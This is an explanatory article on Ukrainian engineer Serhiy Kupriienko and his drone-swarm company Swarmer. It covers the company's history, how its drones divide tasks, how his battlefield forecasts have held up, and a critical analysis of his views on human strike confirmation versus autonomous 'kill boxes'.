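# Serhiy Kupriienko on battlefield autonomy and autonomous weapons

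## Who Kupriienko is and what he means by a drone swarm

Serhiy Kupriienko is a Ukrainian artificial-intelligence engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded Swarmer, a company whose software lets groups of military drones coordinate. English-language sources also spell his name Serhii Kupriienko, Serhiy Kuprienko and Sergey Kuprienko. He led the company from its founding in 2023 until July 2026, while Ukraine and Russia were both sending very large numbers of drones to the front. In those years he gave several long interviews about what drones could and could not do without a pilot, and how much he expected that to change.

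Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Kupriienko worked on consumer products. An undated profile in The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes him as the head of the AI department at the Ukrainian arm of Ring, Amazon's maker of smart doorbells and other home security devices. In *#95 Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer*, a podcast interview from about June 2025, the hosts of The Vertical Space add that he attended Stanford and studied the ethics of AI at the London School of Economics. After Ukraine mobilised, he and a colleague set out to build a shared operating system for robots. He described it to The Air Current as "Skynet with ethical principles in place", a reference to the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

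### From field tests to Nasdaq

Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded Swarmer in May 2023, according to Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*, an interview from about 2024 with the company's managers. The team first tested its software in its own simulator, then spent three weeks at a field base with drone pilots. Moving to combat took another month and a half because the team kept postponing it until soldiers could understand the system. The version that reached the front was deliberately limited to simple operations with a single type of drone. It had a big red button that triggered several safeguards and could bring the drone home. Smith and Lunden (2026), in *Swarmer scoops up UGV maker Ratel Robotics*, date the first operational deployment to April 2024.

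In September 2025 Swarmer closed a $15 million funding round, then the largest publicly announced in Ukrainian defence technology, according to Scroll.media's *Swarmer Raises $15 Million. We Spoke to the Company's Co-Founder About It* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) gives the amount as $18 million. The company, by then based in Austin, Texas, listed on the Nasdaq on 17 March 2026. It sold 3 million shares at $5 each, and they closed that day at $31, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Drone Software Stock Jumps 520% in Best IPO Since Newsmax* (2026).

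Kupriienko resigned as global CEO four months later. On 24 July 2026 Swarmer announced that he would stay in the role but concentrate on technology and lead a new research division, Swarmer Labs. Two days later he resigned with immediate effect, according to dev.ua's *Swarmer co-founder Serhiy Kuprienko has stepped down as CEO*, which cites the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Swarmer does not plan to replace him. Fink now runs the company, while Kupriienko has no executive role but keeps a board seat until 2029, Smith and Lunden write. The chairman is Erik Prince, founder of the private military company Blackwater. Under him, Swarmer has agreed to buy Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of ground robots, for up to $224 million. The purchase was still pending in November, when Swarmer (2026) announced that it intends to sell complete systems as well as software.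 Kupriienko's interviews from 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the company's current plans.

### His commercial interest

He remains a major shareholder. dev.ua reports that he exercised options for almost 4 million shares on 9 August 2026. Those shares would be worth about $20 million at the offer price and about $124 million at the first day's closing price, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options.

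Swarmer's sales are tiny beside those sums. Stock Analysis' *Swarmer, Inc (SWMR)* (2026) lists revenue of $0.31 million and a loss of about $8.5 million for 2025, and revenue of $0.33 million and a loss of about $2.1 million for 2024. Swarmer (2026) reported revenue of $20,325 for the first quarter of 2026 and warned that it expected no further revenue from its historically largest customer. *Ukrainian drone software developer Swarmer increased loss to $7.3 million* (2026) gives second-quarter revenue of $216,400 and a net loss of $7.3 million. With sales this small, the value of the shares depends mostly on what investors expect autonomous drones to do, which is also what Kupriienko forecasts.

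The timing of his interviews matters for the same reason. He recorded The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 247* on 4 July 2024, about ten weeks before Swarmer announced an earlier funding round. He spoke to The Vertical Space while preparing the $15 million round, and one of the hosts there evaluates Ukrainian start-ups as an investor. This does not make his statements false, and he volunteered things a salesman might leave out, including that most of the technologies his product relies on were immature. The Jim Rutt Show labels its transcript rough and unrevised, and some passages are garbled, so its exact wording is weak evidence of what he said.

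Swarmer's main evidence that its product works is its own count of missions. Kupriienko cited more than 70,000 operations in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, from September 2025. The company later reported more than 100,000 since April 2024, a figure Swarmer (2026) repeated with its third-quarter results on 10 November.

The November release describes these as missions that the software "has supported", a loose description that would fit one drone on a planned route as well as an attack in which several drones divided the targets among themselves. If the totals are right, soldiers use the software routinely, which is a real achievement for a young company in a war with heavy jamming. But the totals don't show how many drones flew together, whether they coordinated, or whether a person steered the last stretch. They are also a poor guide to what an army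 would pay, since revenue from the start of 2024 to June 2026 comes to less than $9 a mission. The size of the crew is more informative. Kupriienko told Defense One that the software had cut it from nine people to three (a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator), which saves a great deal of labour but still leaves people running the mission.

### Basic terms

Pilots fly most drones in this war by remote control. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small drone that its pilot steers using live video from its camera. It usually carries an explosive and flies only once. A pilot flies one drone by hand, while an operator sets goals and limits for a group of drones.

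Electronic warfare, or jamming, disrupts the radio link between pilot and drone, or the satellite signals the drone navigates by. One way round jamming is the fibre-optic drone, which receives commands through a thin cable it unspools behind it, so there is no radio link to jam. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. Another way round jamming is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen.

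Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human confirmation is the rule that a person must approve each strike beforehand. A kill box is a bounded area that a commander declares open to attack. In Kupriienko's version, the drones may choose targets inside it themselves.

Swarming is separate from all of these, because a single drone can be an autonomous weapon and a swarm can wait for a person's approval before every strike.

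### Automation, multi-drone control and swarming

Kupriienko uses "swarm" for drones that divide a shared task among themselves and adjust to each other without a person directing each one. Journalists and soldiers use the word more loosely, for almost any large number of drones. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls it one of the most overused words of the war and cites its use for Russia's mass attacks with Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design.

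He distinguishes this from automation, in which each drone carries out instructions fixed in advance. A light show can fly six thousand drones, but the software assigns each one its route beforehand. On The Vertical Space, he said that several drones striking one target from different sides at the same moment are also following a script, and that it would be a shame to call that swarming.

Controlling several drones at once also falls short of a swarm. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system that one battalion uses to deliver cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. They take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The drones fly themselves most of the way,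 but the description doesn't mention them dividing the work among themselves. Swarmer's own product has a mode for controlling several drones from one station, which Kupriienko counts among the simplest in dev.ua's *There is no single 'king' in architecture* (April 2026). On The Vertical Space, he called giving each drone its own order and deadline "just, micromanagement".

He usually explains the difference with an example in which five drones approach and a defender shoots one down. He calls the remaining four a swarm if they immediately regroup and come at the defender from other directions, and automated if they fly on as before.

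When The Vertical Space asked Kupriienko which of his opinions few people in the industry share, he answered that swarming has nothing to do with flying in formation. Generals and executives of large defence companies kept asking which formations his drones flew, and he eventually told his engineers to add some so that he could stop explaining. He traces the expectation of formations to birds, which stay close together because they signal to each other by sight. Drones exchange data by other means, so they can come from widely separated places. He says how they spread out should depend on the enemy's defences and the terrain.

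The definition suits Swarmer, since it puts the company's most ambitious product in a class of its own and much of what others sell in a lower one. It is still useful, because it concerns behaviour that an observer could check. Asked in about June 2025 whether anyone in Ukraine was swarming by his definition, Kupriienko said he had not seen it, apart from whatever the secret services might be doing, and that this was fortunate for his company. He was probably thinking of competitors, but the success he went on to mention was a demonstration in North America a month earlier, when Swarmer's software had already been in combat for more than a year. His answer makes the mission counts look less impressive, because it is hard to read tens of thousands of missions as tens of thousands of swarms. In October 2025 he told Euromaidan Press that he did not regard the few other Ukrainian teams as competitors,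 because all of them were "still too far from true competition".

### How the drones share out a task

Swarmer's design is decentralised, so no lead drone or central computer gives orders. Kupriienko says, in dev.ua's translation, that "there is no single 'king' in the architecture".

A human operator first marks an area, sets the goal and priorities, and excludes places where the drones must not fly, such as near friendly air defences that fire at anything in the air. Each drone then estimates its own chance of completing a task and the chances of the others, from factors such as battery life, distance and payload. The drone with the best chance takes the task, and the operator may never learn which one it was. If the enemy shoots it down before it hits the target, another takes over. If jamming cuts the group off from the operator, the drones stay in contact with each other and carry on.

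Kupriienko said on The Jim Rutt Show that drones can change roles during a mission, so a heavy bomber that has dropped its load can then watch the area. He added that the software follows set patterns of behaviour and that fixed rules limit what the trained AI model may decide. For the time being, he preferred drones that people could understand to ones that were as efficient as possible.

In the same interview he described a case in which the drones cannot communicate even with each other. Jamming cuts the link between two drones, A and B, that have been assigned to hit a tank. A calculates that its own chance of success is 0.75 and, from B's last known position and condition, that B's chance is 0.95, so A holds back. B makes the same two calculations, finds that it has the better chance, and attacks. Once they are clear of the jamming, they exchange data again.

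This works only while the last information the drones shared still matches the facts. A has only the figure for B's chance from when the link broke. The two drones' figures can differ slightly without harm, as long as both drones still rank B above A. The table extends Kupriienko's example with invented changes that happen while the link is down. It assumes that each drone updates its own figure and keeps the old one for the other.

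| Change after the link breaks | A's estimates | B's estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 0.75, B 0.95 | A 0.75, B 0.95 | B attacks |
| B uses more battery than expected | A 0.75, B 0.95 | A 0.75, B 0.85 | B attacks |
| B suffers damage | A 0.75, B 0.95 | A 0.75, B 0.60 | Neither attacks |
| A reaches a much better position | A 0.97, B 0.95 | A 0.75, B 0.95 | Both attack |

In the third case, each drone leaves the tank to the other. The same thing happens if the enemy destroys B during the silence, because A keeps waiting for B. Another drone can take over a lost drone's task only after it learns of the loss, which requires a working link or some other sign. Kupriienko said the same calculation would work for 200 drones. The arithmetic might well be fast enough, but in a group that large many of the estimates would be close together, so a small change in one drone's condition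 could change the order.

### How large the groups are

The highest number Kupriienko has given is 690 drones, which he called a mathematical limit of the software as of about June 2025. He said his team would deal with that limit when they reached it, and that in practice the communication network is a bigger difficulty than the mathematics.

The swarms that the company has described as working are far smaller. In about 2024 Mind.ua reported that the software could combine 10 to 15 drones into a swarm, and that Swarmer could "technically" launch 100, but the main challenge was teaching them to communicate. A year or so later, Kupriienko sketched missions for The Vertical Space that involved between five and 15 drones. In September 2025 Defense One still listed swarms of hundreds among his aims. The figure of 10 to 15 is the company's account of what its software could handle, not a count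 of drones that flew together in a particular attack.

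## Why he expects more autonomy, and how his forecasts have held up

These groups are small, but Kupriienko expects software to take over nearly all the flying. Kryzhanivska (2026) titled her interview with him in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* "Our Goal Is to Replace All UAV Operators". His reasons are jamming, a shortage of pilots, slow human coordination and competition with Russia.

### Jamming and the fibre-optic drone

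In July 2024 Kupriienko told The Jim Rutt Show that many sectors of the front had no GPS at all. An army can respond by adding a navigator to work out where the drone is while the pilot flies it, or by putting more computing power on the drone so it can find its own way. On this view, an army that refuses automation needs larger crews to cope with jamming.

Jamming also breaks the radio link. The drone then drops to the ground or carries on in a straight line, according to a 2024 Reuters report carried by Kyiv Post. Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology accelerator, told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting their targets with 30–50% of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. He thought AI could raise the hit rate to about 80%, and he was already planning for a front where pilots would have no connection to their drones.

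Both armies found it simpler to protect the connection with a cable. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) reports that they had trouble getting machine vision to work in 2024 and early 2025, and switched their effort to producing fibre-optic drones in quantity. Kupriienko did not predict this. He told The Vertical Space that he had not believed in fibre optics at all, apologised, and called himself bad at describing the future.

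His explanation of why he was wrong is convincing. A unit that adopts the cable has to fly a little more slowly and carefully, but otherwise keeps its tactics and needs no retraining. With automation, soldiers have to change how they work for a benefit they have not yet seen. In the National Guard, where Vivdych reported the rise of cable-guided drones from about a fifth to 70%, jamming is no longer much of a reason to automate most drones, though the Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) describes Russia's growing use of a cable-guided version of its Molniya attack drone in several sectors in November.

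The cable has limits, so his argument could still hold. Kupriienko put its reach at about 25 kilometres in mid-2025, and a drone on a cable still needs a pilot for the whole flight. Use of drones with AI is also growing, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). But Kupriienko listed navigation without satellites among the war's technical disappointments. Swarmer had checked the products of more than 16 teams, and its engineers designed the targeting stage on the assumption that navigation would be off by about 300 metres.

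### The shortage of pilots

Kupriienko told The Vertical Space that he opens his pitch to investors by saying that every drone needs at least one pilot and the bigger ones need three to five people. An army that wants to deploy a million drones therefore needs a million pilots. It doesn't have them, so it can't buy the drones.

This is wrong for FPV drones, because an army uses them up one after another, so each pilot can fly many. A million a year is about 2,740 a day. If each pilot on duty flies five a day, 548 pilots can use them all. Allowing two more pilots in training or at rest for each one on duty brings the total to about 1,650. Even if each pilot on duty flies only one a day, the total is about 8,200, less than a hundredth of Kupriienko's figure. The number of flights and the rota are assumptions, and casualties would add to the totals, but no plausible change would bring them near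 a million. A basic FPV pilot can also be replaced quickly. Kupriienko says someone with talent needs two to four weeks of flight training, plus up to as long again to learn to prepare and repair the larger types.

The real limit is how many drones can fly at once in the same place, because 20 FPV drones in the air together need 20 pilots. Kupriienko's account of what commanders want fits this version of the argument much better. He says that when he offered them five drones over a destination, each available within about ten seconds of the last, they answered, roughly, "shut up and take my money".

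Long flights also take up pilots' time. A heavy bomber's target can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, which means flying more than 25 minutes each way for a few minutes of work. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group uses route-planning software so that one pilot can handle up to five bombers, connecting to each only to line up its strike. The cargo system that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described in November 2026 saves labour in the same way. The ministry credits it with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month, but doesn't give the number of deliveries or say whether the battalion also had more drones or people.

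Both are good evidence that one person can do the work of several pilots. They are weaker evidence for Swarmer's most ambitious product, because needing fewer pilots comes from automating the journey, which does not require the drones to divide up tasks among themselves.

Kupriienko told Defense One that the crew had been cut from nine people to three, but this is his own company's figure. If it is typical, the same soldiers could run three times as many missions. Cutting crews much further would require fewer people on the ground. In October 2025 he told Euromaidan Press that one operator could potentially control 20 drones or more, but that the number was lower in practice because each drone needs a team to carry, prepare and check it. In a team with one pilot and two people on the ground, software that does all the flying saves one person in three. Automating the launch may not reduce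 the crew. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, quoted in *One pilot, five bombers*, said that launching drones automatically from ground robots takes more people.

When Swarmer first gave pilots its system, some did not want it because they thought that if the drone flew itself, their commanders would send them to the trenches. Kupriienko told them that they would command five, ten or 50 drones instead, but they said they were still afraid. He has compared their reaction to how people reacted to the arrival of the steam engine. Their fear was reasonable, since he was selling the army a system that would let it use fewer pilots, and it was short of soldiers everywhere else. But the system could also let pilots work farther from the front. Russian forces hunt the best pilots with some of their most expensive missiles, he says, and an operator who only sets goals could work from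 Kyiv or the Carpathians.

### The speed of coordination

Kupriienko's third reason is that people take minutes to agree on something that computers settle in 15 milliseconds. He traces this to a conversation in May 2023 with three or four professional pilots and two ground crew members. He asked them to imagine attacking a building together. For 15 minutes they told him that they were aces and didn't work together. He then suggested that they treat it as a game they could pause whenever they needed to talk, and over the next half hour they began to find ways to help each other, such as bringing explosives that worked well together. He concluded that they had never tried this in real missions because agreeing on one such point would have taken ten minutes.

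Swarmer's data did include pilots who had tried to fly as a group, but never more than three at a time. That seems believable, because the number of pairs who may need to talk rises from three with three pilots to 45 with ten. Colonel Pavlenko, a Ukrainian officer, gave some support for this when he told Janes, a defence publisher, that Russian forces struggle to use more than ten piloted drones against a distant area at the same time. They launch hundreds together, but after 200 kilometres the drones arrive at different times, which gives the defenders time to react.

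The contrast between ten minutes and 15 milliseconds is still unfair to the pilots, who were inventing a plan with people they had never flown with. Swarmer's software chooses among behaviours that engineers wrote beforehand, and the 15 milliseconds exclude the engineers' time. Pilots with a rehearsed drill would also be faster. Kupriienko also says that the computers' time stays the same however large the group becomes, which is hard to reconcile with his view that communication is the main difficulty in large groups.

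The speed helps most when something changes in flight and nobody has time to talk, for example after the enemy shoots down one of the drones, but it helps little if the information is bad. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, warn that autonomy does not make up for unreliable intelligence and that "it can accelerate the consequences". Fink, who now runs Swarmer, has a commercial interest in this point too. Fink and Westlake want NATO to require a link between verified intelligence and autonomous drones, and their example is Swarmer's partnership with Molfar Intelligence, which collects and cross-checks open-source information.

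So far, software has not had to coordinate groups much larger than people can manage. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor relays a Wall Street Journal account of a night attack that used Swarmer's software and three drones, the limit Kupriienko gives for human teams. In August 2026 Militarnyi put the size of coordinated groups at three, eight or even 25 drones, which it judged still far from hundreds over a large area.

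### Russia

In 2024 Kupriienko described Russian engineers as clever and fast but held back by a rigid chain of command. He thought Ukrainians invented faster because they cooperated more freely. But he said that once the Russians have something that works, they can order it mass-produced, even in quantities they can't afford. He concluded that Ukraine had to keep moving faster.

The first half of this has not held up well. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic FPV drones, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), and in June 2025 Ukraine was still racing to catch up in producing them. According to Stepanenko, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert said in May 2025 that Russia was testing drones in groups of two to six that reportedly chose their own targets. But she shares Kupriienko's suspicion of central control, and expected the Kremlin's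 efforts to bring volunteer developers under the state to slow their work on AI.

Kupriienko's view had shifted by October 2025. He now said that Russia had a roadmap that might produce one solution in November and another in December, and that Russia held the initiative while Ukraine reacted.

Russia's drones over Kyiv in 2026 are the best test of the second half. In early February SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals Russian forces had been using to control long-range drones. Russia replaced them with mesh networks, in which each radio passes the signal on to others, so a chain of drones can carry a pilot's commands far beyond the range of any one transmitter and send video back. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes an attack on a Kyiv business centre, footage of which Russian forces released in September. One jet-powered drone hit the building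 while another circled nearly three kilometres up, relaying the signal and recording the strike. By then such drones had been over the capital almost constantly since late summer.

That was quick, and it fits his view that the enemy spreads working solutions fast. Little of the technology was new. The radios found on Russian drones are Chinese, and a researcher at RAND, a US think tank, told Moroziuk that the principle was 15-year-old consumer technology and that the hard part was making it work over long distances while everything moves.

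It fits his argument about jamming less well. Russia replaced a lost link with another link, as both armies had done with fibre optics, and a person still flies the drone. Militarnyi found no public evidence that Russia's massed Shaheds divide targets among themselves or reorganise after losses. But drones in a swarm must also pass data to one another, so the same radios could later carry the coordination Kupriienko has in mind.

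### His dated forecasts

On 4 July 2024 Kupriienko predicted that the turning point would come the following spring. He expected Ukraine to send far fewer drones to the front, each costing $2,000 to $5,000, with 90–95% hitting their targets. At the time, the cheapest drones cost $300 to $400, and the skilled units he worked with were hitting targets with 15–30% of their drones.

On 2 June 2025, with spring over, Stepanenko reported that neither side was using AI drones at scale, and she thought them unlikely to replace cheap FPV drones in the coming months. Kupriienko likewise said at about the same time that 99% of drones were still "remotely controlled toys". In October 2025, OSW's *Game of drones* (2025) still attributed their spread to low cost and easy production. Drone numbers have not fallen since. *Ukraine's battlefield drone experience heads to America* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that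 American military output trails Ukraine's by millions of drones a year.

He did better on the price. Andrii Chulyk, chief executive of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, estimates that an FPV drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, against about $700 for one that a pilot flies at night with some automatic help. Kupriienko's own figures suggest why armies did not rush to make the exchange. Dividing the price of a drone by its hit rate gives the average cost in drones of one hit:

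| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, skilled unit, best case | $300 | 30% | $1,000 |
| Cheap, skilled unit, worst case | $400 | 15% | $2,667 |
| Cheap, poor unit | $400 | 5% | $8,000 |
| Forecast, best case | $2,000 | 95% | $2,105 |
| Forecast, worst case | $5,000 | 90% | $5,556 |

The 5% is a guess by the host, Jim Rutt. For a skilled unit, the more expensive drone is usually the worse buy, even if it hits as often as Kupriienko hoped. It is worth buying when most cheap drones fail, or when pilots and time matter more than drones. Sine Engineering makes a similar case for its own products, arguing that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions.

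When Rutt asked in the same interview what the next year or two would bring, Kupriienko was sure that there would be many fully autonomous drones. A soldier would take a small one out of a backpack, tell it that there was a tank 250 metres to the south, and release it. A year later he described a more demanding version, a drone that a defender could throw in the air to find and strike someone five kilometres ahead, and called it "the silver bullet nobody delivered yet". Neither had become ordinary infantry equipment when the two years ended in July 2026. But some autonomous weapons have probably reached the battlefield. Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?* quotes Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, who wrote in an April 2026 report that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Kupriienko was right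 that such weapons were coming, but wrong to expect many of them by now.

His next forecast was more cautious and much harder to check. In about June 2025 he believed that "real smart features" were still a year away. Asked what they would be, he mainly cited scale, along with drones operating in groups. By that standard, his forecast was again too early. In May 2026 the head of the defence ministry's AI centre told the news agency AFP that swarms were "currently in the testing phase", and a deputy commander-in-chief thought mass deployment possible "in the coming years". Kryzhanivska reports that Kupriienko himself told an interviewer that cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread. She adds that Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months preparing groups of ten or more FPV drones for operational use. RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026) reports that swarms of interceptor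 drones were still in development in April. Seven months after that, the ministry presented a cargo system as new, though it still needs a pilot for the last few minutes.

If he had meant only that some units would get useful automation within a year or so, his forecast would count as a success, given the five-bomber raids and the cargo flights.

He also expected cooperating drones to launch themselves from containers, perhaps a dozen at a time, and cover 10 to 25 kilometres of front for a brigade or regiment, but he gave no date. This was a modest forecast, because he was speaking just after Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine struck air bases with 117 FPV drones hidden deep inside Russia. Those drones did not coordinate with each other, and Kupriienko gave most of the credit to the secret service's logistics. Group launches have become more common since then. *The UK's Defence Investment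 Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Ukraine has destroyed costly air defences with small drones launched from uncrewed boats. It also argues that waiting for fully autonomous swarms means missing gains that simpler automation could bring now. The brigade-level network he described has yet to appear.

Rutt, not Kupriienko, made a failed prediction that is often associated with this interview. Kupriienko asked Rutt to imagine a swarm of 100 drones fighting another swarm of 100, and Rutt guaranteed that this would happen within a year. More than two years later, neither side has swarms at that scale.

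Kupriienko blames some of the delay on the war. He told The Vertical Space that Ukraine is "not a good driver of innovations" on its own, because the army always needs another few hundred thousand of the simple drones it already knows. A new system that fails its first trial quickly gets a bad name, since everyone in the army knows everyone else. When he is in Kyiv, he plans only two weeks ahead. All of this was already true when he made his bet in 2024, and he has since become warier of giving dates. By October 2025 he would say only that it was difficult to name a time when AI would do all the work.

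## Who decides to strike: his views on ethics and rules

Kupriienko has described two ways for people to control a swarm's weapons. In the first, which he presents as Swarmer's rule, a person confirms every strike. In the second, an officer vouches that a kill box holds no civilians or friendly forces, and the drones then choose their own targets inside it. Between 2024 and 2025 he extended the second method from air combat to vehicles on the ground.

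### Confirming every strike

In July 2024, Kupriienko told The Jim Rutt Show that Swarmer had insisted on human confirmation from its first day. The software may cancel a strike it determines is impossible, assign it to another drone or find another way to carry it out, but it may not attack until a person approves. At about the same time, he told Mind.ua that "a person should be responsible for key decisions".

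A year later he told The Vertical Space about an operation he calls "seek and hit". Ten or 15 drones fly to an area, some to search and the rest to strike. A person watches the video and marks a vehicle or some infantry, and a drone with a suitable payload attacks the target. Kupriienko said he would keep the person there because soldiers want a sense of control and because, within 10 to 15 kilometres, the human arrangements for telling friend from foe are more likely to fail.

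He called safety "P zero" in that interview, engineers' slang for the top priority. In 2024, after Rutt said that winning came before avoiding civilian casualties, Kupriienko had given winning the same rank. The two priorities often align, since bombing its own infantry doesn't help an army win, but they can conflict. Kyiv Post, summarizing a report in The Times from about November 2024, says he conceded that some commanders might prefer full autonomy. "We're fighting a war here, and we want to win," he said.

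Confirmation means less when the operator has little time to look. If an operator used the five drones Kupriienko offers commanders as fast as they became available, the operator would have about ten seconds per target, which is plenty for a tank in an open field but very little for a van on a village road. He also says that nobody can take control of 25 armed drones at once if something goes wrong. Checking each target properly therefore limits how many drones one operator can use, which gives an army that wants bigger swarms a reason to drop the check.

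The rule also does not cover everything the software is used for, because a person can approve laying a mine but nobody approves the explosion. dev.ua's *Co-founder of Ukrainian startup Swarmer*, from October 2025, cites an anonymous Ukrainian officer who said that soldiers had used the technology more than a hundred times to lay mines, as well as to attack troops and equipment.

### How the kill box grew

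In 2024, Rutt asked whether human confirmation would also apply when drones fight drones, which could happen too fast for a person. Kupriienko said this was "the answer we chase right now". He then suggested a kill box, in which a person could mark off a block of airspace, declare everything in it an enemy and accept responsibility for any collateral damage. The system would operate on its own inside the block.

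This version is the easiest to justify, because the targets have no crew and a defender who had to approve each shot would probably lose. It still carries some risk, because wreckage falls on whoever is below. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming*, a scholarly paper on military robots, adds that unpredictable events become more likely when several swarms interact, which makes escalation more likely too.

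By about November 2024 he no longer tied the idea to air combat. In Kyiv Post's summary, he envisaged an area containing only enemy targets, where a swarm could operate independently. Although he accepted software that attacks anything in such an area, he rejected software that identifies people by their uniforms. He said Swarmer could program its drones to recognise uniforms and shoot, but "we don't allow it ethically and for safety purposes".

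He described the kill box most fully to The Vertical Space in about June 2025. In this version, the box is on the ground, 35 kilometres away and 500 metres on each side. An officer takes responsibility for declaring it free of civilians and friendly forces. Five drones with ten payloads then find and hit every vehicle that is not already a wreck, "completely autonomous like sending the squad of special forces". He counted this among the simple uses of a swarm. The Air Current presents the kill box as an ordinary option for the operator, who can select targets on a video screen or, if confident that the area is clear, draw a box on a map.

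Drones that hunt for vehicles on their own were probably still a plan. They would have to recognise the vehicles, and Kupriienko said in October 2025 that automatic target recognition was not yet in use.

### Judging an area instead of a target

Kupriienko calls the kill box a NATO standard, and the term does come from military doctrine. But in American doctrine, a kill box only spares pilots and gunners from clearing each attack with the ground commander. They must still identify their targets, a step his version omits. The comparison with special forces also fails, because a squad could recognize a school bus in the area and hold its fire.

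The strike then depends entirely on the officer's word about who is in the box, which is out of date by the time the drones arrive. A heavy bomber needs about 25 minutes to fly 35 kilometres, and a car at 30 kilometres an hour crosses the whole box in one minute. Unless someone keeps watching the area and can call the drones back, the officer is predicting who will be there. Calling them back requires a working radio link, and jamming of such links is one of the main reasons to give drones autonomy.

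The drones also have to know where the box is, and Swarmer's engineers expected navigation to be off by about 300 metres. Kupriienko says his team developed ways to cope with the error. If those fail and a drone's position is wrong by that much along one side of the box, 60% of the ground it searches lies outside. An officer could allow for the error by vouching for an extra 300 metres in every direction, but the area would then measure 1,100 metres on each side and be almost five times as large.

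With a kill box, therefore, a human judges an area in advance instead of each target at the moment of the strike. An officer who orders a minefield makes a similar decision. The kill box is better in some ways, because the danger ends with the mission and the drones can ignore people on foot. It could be reasonable for a patch of sky, or for a fortified position that civilians left long ago and that someone is still watching, but it would be reckless on a road behind the front.

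### Whether it fits what Fink says

Fink, then Swarmer's US chief executive, gave a much stricter account in May 2026, in an AFP report carried by Malay Mail. He said that technology could not yet be trusted with strategic decisions, or even tactical ones "about what's a valid target", and that Swarmer did not want its systems to decide that: "We want the humans to be in charge." He described two ways of using the product and did not mention a kill box. In one, the drones fly themselves to an area and pilots take over for the attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes.

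The two positions are compatible on a narrow reading. If an officer has declared everything in the box an enemy, a human has decided what is a valid target, and the drones only have to find it. This reading fits the airspace version fairly well but not the ground version, in which the software has to judge which objects are vehicles and which of those are already wrecks. Those are tactical decisions about valid targets, and Fink says he does not want the company's systems to make them.

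The two men's statements are easier to reconcile if they refer to different times. Fink said that the technology was "not at the point" where people could trust it, which does not rule out a kill box later, and Kupriienko was describing something his company had probably not yet fielded. Fink now runs Swarmer, so his rule is the better guide to what the company says it sells.

### Anger, explanations and the cage

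Kupriienko's moral case for letting machines decide starts with the anger soldiers feel in combat. He told Rutt that soldiers who come under mortar fire from a forest may want to destroy the whole forest, whatever the consequences, and that a machine would not. Rutt agreed and brought up My Lai, where American soldiers massacred Vietnamese villagers in 1968.

This is a good argument against leaving a furious soldier with a weapon, but a weaker one for the kill box. A furious officer could draw a box around the forest, and the drones would carry out the order without the reluctance a human pilot might feel. The US Army's inquiry into My Lai also found that officers had planned the operation on the false assumption that the civilians would have left for market before the troops landed. A drone would not have killed the villagers out of revenge, but it would have had no basis for rejecting that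 assumption.

He also argues that well-built AI can trace every decision back to its reasons. This is believable for the way his drones share out tasks. In his tank example, an investigator could later read the estimates used to choose which drone attacked. Target recognition is harder to trace because modern computer vision relies on neural networks, and when Rutt called these opaque black boxes, Kupriienko answered "absolutely". Investigators could still be left not knowing why the software mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

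Kupriienko calls the fixed rules around the model a "cage" for its decisions, and gave the kill box as an example. The kill box can stop a drone from attacking outside a set area if the drone knows where it is, but it can't prevent an officer from putting the box in the wrong place. The software's set patterns of behaviour also let neighbouring units know what a swarm will do next.

Kupriienko did not expect to put clarity before efficiency for long. In July 2024 he thought he would return to the question in a year or two, "when we will be ready". Almost two years later, Fink still did not think the technology was ready. Kupriienko also said he would personally shoot the first person to bring ChatGPT to the battlefield, because it was a very bad idea "for the moment". He objected that people could not understand or predict what such a system would do.

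His own account of computer vision is a strong reason to keep a person involved. In 2024 he said nobody could take a model trained on cats and other internet photos and apply it to forests, tanks and camouflage. In 2025 he said of the whole field that "there is nothing that works on the battlefield". He added that an enemy will try to fool the software, much as a sticker can hide a person from some civilian systems.

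Other Ukrainians had reached the same conclusion from experience. In a spring 2025 interview, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* (Nover), the think-tank researcher Kateryna Bondar described software that had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those involved decided they could not hand such decisions to a machine. Every branch of the forces she had spoken to said the same. She thought the army kept people in the loop more for safety than for ethics, since the software still made too many mistakes.

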